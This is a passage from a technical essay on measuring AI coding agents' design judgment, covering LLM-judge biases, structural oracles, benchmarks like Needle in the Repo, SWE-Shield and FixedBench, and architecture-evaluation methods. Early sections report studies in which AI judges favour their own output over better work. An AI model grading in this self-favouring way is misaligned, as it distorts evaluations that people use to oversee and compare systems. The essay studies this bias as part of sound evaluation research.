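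The critic may favor long programs. On all 480 projects, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by eight points on design and writes far more code. On the 50 smaller projects, the two write similar amounts, and their design scores are almost equal, at 49.1% and 48.7%. This pattern could also mean that Opus is better at organising large programs. Gemini's programs were more than seven times as long as the originals on the smaller projects, but it scored only 31.4% on design, which counts against a simple preference for length.

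### Judges can favor their own work

A language-model judge may have written some of the code it grades, or be closely related to the model that did. Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it.

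Epoch AI found a similar preference when it tested models on staff work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best two models averaged 65%. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so human graders saw a difference that the automatic scores did not show.

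Neither study is about judging code quality, and a rubric leaves less room for preference than an open question about which work is better. But small biases could matter a great deal on a benchmark with blockers. If a judge decides five blockers and agents normally pass each one 90% of the time, an agent clears all five in 59% of attempts. If the judge passes its own model on each blocker 93% of the time, that model clears all five in 70% of attempts. The difference of about 11 points is as large as the whole spread between the eight models on FrontierCode 1.1. Lu and colleagues don't name the model that acts as judge, so nobody outside Cognition can tell which agent would benefit.

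A judge that gives its own patches high scores isn't necessarily biased, because those patches may be better. To check for bias, experts can grade the same patches. If the judge gives its own patches 80 on average where experts give 70, and gives other models' patches 72 where experts give 68, it overrates its own by 10 points and the others by 4. It therefore favors its own patches by 6 points. This comparison assumes that the experts don't know which model wrote each patch.

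Other biases are easier to test for. A judge that compares two solutions may favor whichever comes first, so evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count only the verdicts that stay the same. FrontierCode mostly avoids this problem because its judges check each patch against a criterion instead of against another patch. To test for length bias, evaluators can add harmless comments or split simple statements over more lines and check whether the score changes. Running a judge on the same patch several times shows how consistent its verdicts are, which matters most for patches near the threshold.

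### A judge can agree with experts and be wrong with them

The natural way to validate a judge is to compare its grades with those of experts. High agreement is good evidence that the judge can reproduce expert opinion, but it can be poor evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

In Borg and colleagues' data, the rule that flags every file longer than 275 lines matches the expert consensus on about 278 of 304 classes, for a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.73. The rule uses only file length, yet a language-model judge with the same kappa would look like an excellent substitute for the experts.

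The underlying problem is that experts can share a bias. Suppose that each expert's rating is the sum of three independent parts:

rating = *T* + *B* + noise.

*T* is how easy the code really is to change, and *B* is a bias that all the experts share, such as excessive dislike of long files. Suppose *T* has variance 1, *B* has variance 2, and each expert's random noise has variance 1. One judge has the same bias as the experts, and another has no such bias. Both have as much random noise as an expert.

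| Judge | Correlation with an expert | Correlation with real ease of change |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the experts' bias | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Doesn't share it | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The second judge is much better at predicting how easy the code will be to change, but an evaluator who chose the judge that agreed more with experts would pick the first. Averaging ratings from more experts wouldn't change this choice.

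These variances are made up, and real experts may share much less error. The four-company study has too few systems to measure the shared error, but a judge trained to imitate either of its two consultants would have predicted the later work as poorly as that consultant did.

Language-model judges can pick up experts' errors in several ways. They are trained on developers' writing about code, including any popular but mistaken beliefs about design. They grade against criteria that experts wrote, including any mistakes in them. And if a benchmark's builders revise the judge's prompt until its scores match their own, the judge also picks up the errors in their scoring.

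This is not a defect for FrontierCode's central question, whether a maintainer would merge a patch, because the judge is supposed to reproduce the maintainer's preferences, including any odd ones. But Lu and colleagues also present the scores as a signal of maintainable code. To check that, someone would have to make the same later change to patches with high and low scores and record how much work each took. In the jsonschema task, for example, they could redirect the warnings to a file in both versions and count the edits, which would also show whether the fault should have been a blocker.

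## Can design rules be checked automatically?

A program can reliably check a design rule about something visible in the code, such as which part imports which. Such a check, called a structural oracle, gives consistent results without a reviewer. But someone has to choose the rule first, and many important rules are hard to express as patterns in code. In recent benchmarks, agents nearly always followed simple structural rules that the task spelled out. They did worse when they had to infer the rule, though faulty checks may have caused some of those failures.

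### Rules that run as tests

ArchUnit, a free Java library, lets a team write rules about dependencies and run them alongside its ordinary tests. It reads the compiled program, works out which classes use which others, and fails the test if it finds a forbidden dependency.

If the code-search tool were written in Java, this rule would have caught the import that made its file reader depend on the command-line module:

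```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..reader..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..commandline..");
```

A package is a named group of classes, and the two dots stand for any number of packages. Other short rules forbid dependency cycles or state which layers of a program may use which others.

ArchUnit only finds dependencies that exist in the code. In the hard-coded version of the tool, adding a language requires edits in up to five places, but none of them has to import another, so an import rule would not detect the problem.

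Reflexion models compare a program's whole structure with the one an engineer has in mind. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) describe the method in *Software Reflexion Models*. The engineer draws the program's main parts as boxes, adds arrows for the expected calls between them, and writes a map that assigns source files to boxes. A tool then extracts the real calls and compares them with the arrows. A call that the engineer expected and the tool found is a convergence. An unexpected call is a divergence, and an expected call that the tool can't find is an absence.

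In the main example, a Unix expert examined the memory system of NetBSD, an unfamiliar version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. The map took seven lines, and the expert worked through several models in an hour. One divergence was that the file system called the pager, another part of the memory system. The expert concluded that this unexpected dependency was justified because the file system used information from the pager to run faster.

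Other divergences were real faults. Murphy and colleagues found a few places where a program broke its own layering. In a compiler that students had trouble changing, they found divergences between almost every pair of parts. They think these divergences explain some of the students' trouble, although they didn't measure the effect.

An engineer can investigate a divergence before deciding whether it is a fault. An automatic benchmark has to decide in advance.

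### Needle in the Repo

*Needle in the Repo*, from March 2026, applies this kind of check to agents. Zhu and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ repositories, called probes. Each comes with a request that has a clean solution and a tempting shortcut. The probes cover nine dimensions of maintainability, such as reusing existing code, dividing responsibilities and controlling dependencies. Ten probes have a single request, and eleven have several in a row.

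The agent sees the code and an ordinary request that doesn't mention design. Hidden functional tests then check what the program does, and a structural oracle written for that probe checks how the code is organised. A solution must pass both.

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, 11 as agents and 12 through direct calls to the model. On average, the configurations solved 36.2% of the probes, and the best two solved 57.1%. They averaged 4.3% on dependency control and 15.2% on dividing responsibilities.

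It would be easy to conclude from these scores that agents write working code with bad structure. Most of the failures were more basic than that:

| Outcome | Share of 483 attempts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural oracle | 36.2% | 175 |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural oracle | 13.3% | 64 |
| Failed only the tests | 31.5% | 152 |
| Failed both | 10.4% | 50 |
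| Did not compile | 8.7% | 42 |

The agents could read the repository but couldn't compile or run anything, which is a serious handicap in C++. The 4.3% for dependency control comes from 2 successes in 46 attempts on two probes. Zhu and colleagues list both probes among those where agents typically started the right restructuring but didn't complete it across the repository, so the code failed to compile or failed both checks. Agents that could compile their code might have done much better.

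The 64 attempts that failed only the structural oracle are more informative, and they make up about 27% of the solutions that passed the tests. The paper's table of individual probes adds up to only 32 such attempts, which would lower the share to 15%, but 64 fits the rest of the paper's results. Each configuration had only one attempt at each probe.

One probe shows why the method is useful. The agent has to write the code that passes data from one module to a neighbouring one. In 15 of 23 solutions, the function that passed the data also validated it or added to it, which was the receiving module's job. The program worked, but a developer who later changed the validation could easily overlook the part in the wrong module. All seven successes behind the 15.2% score for dividing responsibilities came from this probe, because no configuration solved the second one.

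### Should four copies of `add` fail?

In the probe with the `add` function, most configurations wrote a separate copy for each of the four numeric types. The oracle looks for a generic definition and allows at most one version for a specific type, so the copies fail and this template passes:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

This verdict is defensible. If someone later calls `add` with two `unsigned int` values, the template works, but the four copies cause a compiler error. The agents also had a hint, because the file that calls `add` used all four types from the first step, even though the request at that point covered only `int`.

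But the two versions don't behave identically. Suppose someone adds two `short` values of 30,000. With the four copies, C++ uses the `int` version and returns 60,000. The template returns a `short`, which usually can't hold more than 32,767, so the result is −5,536. The template also accepts text strings and joins them, which the task didn't require.

Most C++ reviewers would probably suggest the template, but few would block a merge over four duplicated one-line functions. The oracle can only pass or fail a change, so it penalizes an agent as much for this duplication as for putting validation in the wrong module.

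Agents can also generalise too much. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which classifies failures of coding agents, counts over-engineering a trivial task as a defect called "unwarranted abstraction". None of the nine dimensions in *Needle in the Repo* covers this, so an agent that makes everything generic could score well even if it can't judge when generic code is worthwhile.

### What text matching gets wrong

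Many of the oracles search the source code for particular words. In one probe, the repository already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the agent must add a short form such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution passes the short form to the existing validator. The oracle looks for `std::stoi` and `std::isdigit`, two standard C++ functions for handling digits, to catch agents that write a second validator. It also looks for a function called `ParseInlineFilter` together with repeated field names and error messages.

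The table applies the published part of this oracle to three invented solutions.

| Solution | Is the design good? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second validator that uses `std::stoi` | No | Fails, correctly |
| Second validator called `ReadFilter` that uses `std::from_chars` | No | Passes |
| Existing validator, plus a comment that mentions `std::stoi` | Yes | Fails, unless the oracle ignores comments |

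Zhu and colleagues say that these searches are clues for one repository and don't measure maintainability on their own. They also tried each oracle on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which should prevent mistakes on the kinds of solution they thought of. But no configuration solved this probe, which could mean that the task is too hard or that the oracle is too strict. A few experienced C++ developers could help settle this by trying the probe, but the paper reports no human scores.

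Another oracle checks for a new type with a name like `SortView` or `IHitSorting`. Zhu and colleagues argue that the repository's existing types establish this pattern. The check is fair if they do, but an agent that builds the right type under another name could fail, as it could on the SWE-bench test that requires a function called `get_annotation`.

A behavioural test would sometimes be better. An evaluator could change the existing validator to reject a priority of 3, rebuild the program and try the short form, `priority=3`, again. If the program still accepts it, the agent must have written a second validator, whatever it called the function.

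### Rules from code review

Rules could also come from a project's own reviewers. The benchmark SWE-Shield, presented in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), takes its rules from comments on past pull requests. A language model extracts design suggestions from the comments and checks whether developers adopted them. It then merges related suggestions into "design constraints", which state a problem, the acceptable solutions and when each solution applies. After annotators removed poor matches, 1,787 constraints remained for 495 issues in six projects.

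One constraint from Django, a web framework, requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, not every operating-system error. This decision is specific to the project, but it concerns error handling more than how the program is divided into parts.

Ordinary tests could check some design constraints. An early fix for duplicate results in Django used `distinct()` and passed its tests, but developers reverted it because it failed on the PostgreSQL database. After nearly ten years, they settled on a different method, `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests. Running a test for this failure on PostgreSQL would have caught the mistake.

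To grade a patch, three language models vote on whether it satisfies each constraint, violates it, or does something to which the constraint doesn't apply. These are the results for the issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent and model | Passes the tests | Satisfies every applicable constraint | Violates at least one | No constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
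| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |

The paper's text gives the highest pass rate as 76%, but the detailed results add up to 77%. Agents passed the tests on 13% to 43% of the harder issues from SWE-Bench Pro and satisfied the constraints on 39% to 50% of them.

The satisfaction rate is lower than it should be because it counts patches with no applicable constraint as failures. Without those patches, the three agents in the table satisfied every applicable constraint in 43% to 54% of the remaining patches.

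It is also unclear how well people would do. Yu and colleagues mention that some merged human patches break the constraints too, but don't report how many. The share could be large, since maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written golden patches.

### Do tests predict compliance?

Yu and colleagues used Cramér's *V* to measure the link between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints. *V* is 0 when the two results are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. The highest value for any agent was Lingxi's 0.1157, which they call negligible. Of Lingxi's patches that passed the tests, 36% satisfied the constraints, compared with 24% of those that failed the tests.

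The paper says it excludes patches to which no constraint applied, but its values match its table only if those patches count as not satisfying the constraints. The correct values could be higher or lower, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate them.

Language models grade the patches, and their mistakes also weaken any measured link. In a check of 318 patches, human experts agreed with the models' verdicts 80.8% of the time. If the other verdicts were random mistakes, they would shrink a true *V* of about 0.19 to roughly 0.12, which is too small a drop to hide a strong link.

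The other evidence for the grading is weaker than it looks. At least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases, but three graders who each picked one of three labels at random would do so 78% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79 between the experts and the models, which seems too high for their 80.8% agreement. If the experts used each label about as often as the models did, chance agreement would be at least one third, and kappa would be at most 0.71. The 0.79 may instead measure agreement between the two experts. The experts also seem to have reviewed the models' verdicts instead of grading the patches blind, which would tend to increase agreement.

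### Does telling agents the rules help?

Yu and colleagues also gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in the share of patches with a violation, 6.35 points, from 37.15% to 30.80%. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and most models passed slightly fewer tests than before.

If the agents had broken the constraints only because they didn't know them, the improvement should have been much larger. In one case, an agent recognised that it should reuse Django's existing code for minimum and maximum values, but still wrote its own version for some situations. Grading mistakes may also account for some of the remaining violations. If the grading models wrongly flag one good patch in five, even perfect patches would show a 20% violation rate.

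Tests could replace the language-model vote for some constraints. *SWE-Gate* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns review comments into tests, with 303 tasks from 75 Python repositories. Each task includes a patch that passes the functional tests but breaks the reviewer's rule, so the benchmark's builders can confirm that the extra tests detect the fault. This works for rules about error messages or the order of results, but is harder for rules about which module should contain the logic for a decision.

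### Constraint decay

Structural rules may also make it harder for agents to write working code. In *Constraint decay* (2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti asked agents to build the server for a blogging site from scratch. Every version of the task required the same functions and used the same 291 automatic test checks. The simplest version specified only the web framework. Others added up to three requirements: four layers in separate directories, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

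Eight combinations of agent and model did reasonably well on the simplest version. When all three requirements applied, the share of test checks they passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Dente and colleagues call this drop constraint decay.

The agents mostly followed the rules but wrote more bugs. Among runs with structural requirements that passed all the tests, at most 0.7% broke a rule. Scoring every run that broke a rule as zero never lowered an average by more than 2.7 points.

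Requiring the four layers also lowered scores less than requiring a database did, by 9.1 points on average compared with 14.3 for SQLite and 19.3 for PostgreSQL. MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly higher when the task added only the layers. The simplest version of the task didn't require a database, so an agent could presumably keep everything in memory. Part of the decline therefore comes from the database making the task harder.

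The architecture check was fairly lenient. It required at least three of the four layers to exist as directories and forbade lower layers from importing higher ones. But the instructions also said that only the service layer may use the data-access layer. A request handler that imports the data-access layer directly breaks that rule but passes the check, because it is importing a lower layer. An agent could also put all the site's logic in the request handlers, leave the service layer nearly empty, and still pass. So the 0.7% is evidence that agents obey the rules the check covers, but they may break the others more often.

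### Obeying a rule and choosing a design

Agents seem to follow design rules less reliably when they have to work out more for themselves. When Dente and colleagues stated the rules, almost all the working programs passed the structural checks. When Zhu and colleagues left agents to infer the right structure from the repository, about a quarter of the working solutions failed. In SWE-Shield, where the rules came from old review discussions, 36% to 43% of patches in the Verified part violated at least one. The models and checks differ too much for a precise comparison, and all the models are older than the best ones available now. Telling agents SWE-Shield's constraints also had a small effect, which suggests that not knowing a rule is only part of the problem. Rules differ in difficulty too, since it is easier to put each layer in its own directory than to recognise when existing code fits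 a new case.

In all three studies, though, someone else had already made the main design decision. An agent that finds and follows a project's conventions is useful to the project's maintainers, but architectural judgment matters most when there is no convention yet. At the first step of the code-search problem, for example, nobody had decided whether each language should have its own record, and a team could write a rule to enforce that design only after choosing it.

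A perfect score on such rules doesn't guarantee that a program is easy to change. A team could require its processing steps to communicate only through shared tables and never call one another. Parnas's flowchart program would obey these rules, and his information-hiding program would break them. Yet by Parnas's count the information-hiding program is easier to change, which he could show only by listing changes the program might later need.

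## Which future changes should a design be judged against?

Every judgment about design depends on a list of possible changes like the one Parnas drew up, even if nobody writes it down, because a structure that makes one change easy may not help with another. Software architects have had formal methods for making these lists since the 1990s. But people are not very good at predicting changes, and the evaluator's choice of changes can determine which design is judged better.

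### Scoring a design against a list of changes

Kazman, Abowd and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, present an early method called SAAM (Software Architecture Analysis Method). It has six steps:

1. Users, developers and owners list ways they might use or change the system, often in one sentence each.
2. Evaluators describe the architecture in enough detail to trace each scenario through it.
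3. They separate direct scenarios, which the architecture already supports, from indirect ones, which require changes to it, and decide which matter most.
4. For each indirect scenario, they work out which parts would have to change and how much work that would take.
5. They look for parts that several unrelated scenarios would change, since such a part probably has too many responsibilities.
6. They combine the results into an overall assessment.

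In a later method, ATAM (Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method), evaluators consider several qualities together, such as speed, security and ease of change. They look for risks and for sensitivity points, which are design decisions that strongly affect one quality. A decision that affects several qualities is a tradeoff point. In Parnas's program, fetching every character through a function call is a tradeoff point because it makes the storage format easy to change but can slow the program down.

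Bengtsson, Lassing and colleagues developed SAAM into ALMA (architecture-level modifiability analysis). *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?* (Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet) describes ALMA's five steps: set a goal, describe the architecture, collect possible changes, estimate their effects and interpret the results. The goal comes first because it determines which changes to collect. An evaluator needs difficult changes to find risks and likely changes to predict maintenance costs. Comparing two designs requires changes that they handle differently.

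To predict costs, ALMA multiplies the cost *C* of each change by its probability *p* and averages over the *n* changes on the list:

average cost = (*C*₁*p*₁ + *C*₂*p*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*p*ₙ) / *n*.

Here is an invented example for the code-search tool, in which building the parser interface at step 1 takes 3 extra hours.

| Possible change | Chance | Hours with hard-coded languages | Hours with the parser interface |
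|---|---|---|---|
| Add three languages | 60% | 8 | 3 |
| Print results in another format | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Search inside compressed files | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Expected total | | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The interface saves 3 hours on average, exactly as long as it took to build, so the two designs tie. Only the first change affects the comparison.

### How well do people predict changes?

In 1999, Lassing and colleagues analyzed Sagitta 2000/SD, a Dutch customs system that was expected to take more than 60 person-years to develop. They interviewed people involved in the project and collected 13 possible changes. About a year and a half later, they compared this list with the 117 change requests the project had received. They removed 61 that were bug reports, which left 56.

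Only 5 of the 56 requests matched any of the 13 predicted changes, and 9 of those 13 had not come up. Under ALMA's criteria, 11 requests were complex, and Lassing and colleagues had foreseen two of them. They expected one of those two, a change to the business process, to affect only the tables of one component, but hidden dependencies forced the developers to change the system's structure.

The most damaging unexpected change was the need for several people to work on a large customs declaration at once. It affected almost every component because the original requirements assumed that only one staff member would work on a declaration at a time, and none of the architecture diagrams showed this assumption. Lassing and colleagues concluded that they should have questioned the requirements, since errors and omissions in the original requirements had led to half of the 56 requests.

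The method was also only moderately good at recognising which changes were complex. A developer who had worked on the requests classified the 52 they could judge and agreed with the method on 39, a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.42. The method missed 11 of the 20 requests that the developer considered complex, mostly because those requests involved a few intricate components.

This evidence comes from a single system over a short period, and some of the missing changes may have come later. Lassing and colleagues also looked more for difficult changes than for likely ones, and they interviewed few users. Still, a benchmark should penalize an agent for failing to foresee a change only if a skilled person with the same information could have foreseen it.

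### When does an abstraction pay for itself?

An abstraction that takes 3 hours to build and saves 5 if a particular change arrives saves time on average only if that change is more than 60% likely (5*p* > 3). At 30%, it loses an average of 1.5 hours. If the Sagitta developers had built such an abstraction for each of the 13 predicted changes, they would have spent 39 hours and saved 20 by the time of the follow-up.

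Many developers therefore prefer to build nothing until they need it. The case for waiting is stronger than the simple calculation suggests, because everyone who reads the code has to understand an unused abstraction, and someone may have to work around it. If the abstraction wastes one hour when the change never comes, building it saves time on average only when 5*p* > 3 + (1 − *p*), which raises the threshold to 67%.

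Waiting also lets the team learn what the change is before designing for it. If the team can restructure the code in 4 hours when the change arrives, building early saves 4 hours instead of 5, and the threshold (ignoring the wasted hour) is 75%. Coding agents could raise the threshold further if they make restructuring faster.

But waiting is a bad policy for decisions that would take a lot of work to reverse. If 3 hours of work now would avoid 100 hours later, doing it now saves time on average whenever the change is more than 3% likely. Sagitta's rule of one person per declaration was probably closer to this kind of decision. "Build nothing until it is needed" is a good default for a local choice, such as whether to write a generic function, but a much worse one for an assumption that will spread through the whole program.

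Teams face the same question about code they already have. Cai and Sullivan, in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, describe two engineers who wanted to restructure a tool because its design slowed new features. Their managers refused because the work would interrupt the enhancements the customer was paying for, and the engineers had no figures to offer. Cai and Sullivan suggest estimating what an expected sequence of changes would cost under each design, then subtracting the cost of switching from the savings, including delayed revenue and the value of being able to decide later.

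### Modularity as an option

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued that a module is similar because a team can try to write a better version and keep the old one if it fails.

Their formula for the net option value of a module, as Cai, Huynh and Xie present it in *A Framework and Tool Supports for Testing Modularity of Software Design*, is

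NOV = max over *k* of [σ √*n* *Q*(*k*) − *C*(*n*) *k* − *Z*].

Here *k* is the number of replacements the team tries, *n* is the module's complexity and *C*(*n*) is the cost of one attempt. The "technical potential" σ measures how much the results of different attempts could vary, so it is low for a module that nobody is likely to improve. *Q*(*k*) is the expected value of the best of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, counting the best as zero if it is negative. *Z* is the cost of changing other modules that depend on this one.

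Suppose σ√*n* is 10 and each attempt costs 2.

| Attempts (*k*) | Expected benefit | Cost of attempts | Value before subtracting *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 |

Three attempts are best. If nothing else depends on the module's internals, *Z* is 0 and the option is worth 2.9. If a replacement would cause 5 units of work elsewhere, every row becomes negative, so the team would do better to leave the module alone and the option is worth nothing. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) add up the option values of all the modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular structure. The investment is justified if the result is positive.

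Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied this theory to Parnas's program and got results consistent with his conclusions. The results are encouraging, but this wasn't a hard test because they already knew his conclusions. Cai and Sullivan later found that the theory leaves out indirect effects, in which changing one module forces a change in a second, which then forces a change in a third.

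An option calculation requires an estimate of σ for each module rather than a list of specific changes, but that estimate is still a guess about where change will be valuable.

### The choice of changes can pick the winner

Cai and colleagues used option values to compare two designs for a program that edits drawings. When a shape changes, the program has to notify whatever displays it. The object-oriented design keeps the notification code in the ordinary classes, while the aspect-oriented design moves it into separate units. The researchers added requirements one at a time, either to watch more objects or to watch more properties, such as position as well as color.

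| Changes so far | Value of object-oriented design | Value of aspect-oriented design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 3.84 |
| Four more objects to watch | 3.39 | 5.03 |
| One more property to watch | 3.57 | 3.87 |
| Two more properties | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| Four more properties | 4.61 | 4.15 |

An earlier comparison by Hannemann and Kiczales favored the aspect-oriented design for adding both objects and properties, and that result holds if each change happens once. But every new property needs another notification unit that depends on the watched objects, which makes those objects harder to change. An evaluator will therefore always prefer the aspect-oriented design when testing only new objects, but will prefer the other design when testing several new properties.

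The same problem can affect a ranking of agents. Suppose an evaluation has ten tasks, each with an optional abstraction that takes 3 hours to build and saves 5 hours if a certain change arrives. In five tasks, the project description makes the change 90% likely, and in the other five only 10%. The table shows the expected extra hours for three imaginary agents.

| Agent's policy | Changes arrive as often as the descriptions suggest | All ten arrive | None arrive |
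|---|---|---|---|
| Always build the abstraction | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Never build it | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Build it only when the change is likely | 17.5 | 40 | 15 |

The third agent has the best judgment, but it wins only in the first column. An agent that makes everything generic wins when every anticipated change arrives, and one that always takes the shortcut wins when the follow-up changes never need an abstraction.

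An evaluation that gives agents successive requirements needs some tasks where the obvious extension is never requested, and it has to count the work of building the first version as well as the work of changing it. It can also include changes that an unnecessary layer makes harder, such as removing a feature. Cai and colleagues suggest generating at least one change for every design decision when nobody knows which changes to expect. That leaves the evaluator less freedom to pick a winner by choosing the changes, but if all these changes count equally, agents get as much credit for preparing for unlikely changes as for likely ones.

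### Can over-engineering be measured in the patch itself?

Measuring unnecessary code directly would avoid having to choose future changes. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tried this on 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

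On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human patches. But when Goel and colleagues also checked how removing each block changed the program's behaviour, human patches did better by 4.5 percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether agents or people write more unneeded code.

This method also can't detect many unnecessary abstractions. For example, an agent might build a parser interface for a tool that will only ever search Python. The rest of the program calls that interface, so removing its definition breaks the program, and the definition counts as needed. Someone would have to write a simpler version of the whole program to show that the interface was unnecessary.

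*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language-model judges to explain why some successful patches were longer than the golden patch. The judges flagged about 60% of these patches as verbose and 50–65% as going beyond the task, but only about 10% as generally over-engineered. Small fixes give an agent few chances to over-engineer, so the over-engineered share could be higher in larger projects.

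### Testing the judgment itself

An evaluator could give an agent two working designs and a description of the project, then ask which design suits the project better. This tests judgment separately from the ability to write code. The evaluator would determine the correct answers by measuring how much work later changes took in each design, and the plainer design should be the correct answer for some pairs.

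Agents could also forecast changes. An evaluator could take a project as it stood on some past date, list possible changes, and ask the agent for the probability of each within 18 months. The date has to be recent enough that the model didn't see the outcomes in training. The evaluator could measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Sagitta list, a forecaster who gave every change a 90% chance would have scored 0.56, and one who gave every change 30% would have scored 0.21.

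An agent's forecasts also help to explain a bad design. If the agent estimates a 10% chance of new languages and still puts a lot of work into an interface for them, it has made a poor decision by its own estimate. If it estimated 90%, it may only have forecast badly.

Existing studies partly address this question. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025), Microsoft Copilot found risks and sensitivity points that students had missed in the same scenarios, although the results varied between groups. Finding more risks is useful only if they are real, and students are a weak baseline. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) proposes having agents carry out SAAM and ATAM continuously, because teams have found these methods hard to adopt.

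In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou and Li (2025) asked five models to justify the decisions in 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The models gave 63% to 72% of the reasons that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' reasons matched an expert's. The other reasons aren't necessarily wrong, since experts rarely write down every consideration. But a model that lists enough reasons will include most of the right ones, even if it can't identify which of them should determine the decision.

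An agent's choice should also stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the wording of a prompt produced structurally different systems for the same task. Its own experiment measured eleven structural properties under four sets of instructions. The instructions changed the structure of code added to one architecture but not the other, while an AI reviewer concerned with cohesion affected both. Testing an agent with one prompt and one starting design is therefore not enough to establish how it makes architectural decisions.

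### Can agents leave working code alone?

Sometimes the right decision is to leave the code as it is. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built the FixedBench benchmark from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They applied the golden patch first, then gave the agent the original bug report. Since the bug was already fixed, the agent passed only if it changed nothing except tests, comments or documentation.

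The five models made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions had a large effect on how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

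Agents often edited the code even after discovering that the bug was gone. Sonnet recognised this about equally often with the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of attempts), but it was much more likely to stop when told that it could. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

An agent that never edits anything would get a perfect score on these tasks, so Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 tasks where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited the broken code in 29% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 23%, compared with 35% and 40% when the code was already correct. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, and the broken ones involved harder bugs. But an agent that could tell whether code needed work should edit broken code clearly more often than correct code.

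The instruction that helped most on the fixed code also made the models edit the broken code less often, in 19% and 6% of cases. It seems to have made them more reluctant to edit without making them better at deciding when to.

FixedBench tests whether an agent can decide if a change is needed, which is simpler than deciding how to design one. A closer test of architectural judgment would ask for a feature that needs only a two-line edit, in a repository where a larger restructuring is tempting but unjustified. It would also need matching tasks where the restructuring is worth doing, because otherwise an agent that never restructures anything would get full marks.

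## What happens when agents keep extending their own code?

An evaluator can request several changes in turn and see how the agent copes with code it wrote earlier, instead of guessing which changes a program will need. In benchmarks that request changes this way, agents' programs become more tangled and repetitive, and agents complete fewer of the later requests. But the evidence that the tangled code causes the later failures is weak. In SlopCodeBench, a program's length predicted later trouble better than how tangled it was.

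### How SlopCodeBench works

SlopCodeBench, the source of the code-search tool, has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that didn't test design decisions or that a leading agent could solve in one go.

The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the program should do, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. It gets no tests, function names or file layout. At the next checkpoint, it gets new requirements and the files it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its design again from the code. In the main experiment, the agent's instructions are to write a program that fully meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do."

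After each checkpoint, hidden tests run the program from the outside. Orlanski and colleagues report three pass rates:

- **Strict:** the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- **Isolated:** the program passes every test for the current checkpoint.
- **Core:** the program passes the tests for behaviour that the requirements state or show.

### Erosion and verbosity

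Orlanski and colleagues also compute two static metrics at each checkpoint. Structural erosion is meant to detect agents that keep adding logic to functions that are already complicated. Each function has a "mass" that depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

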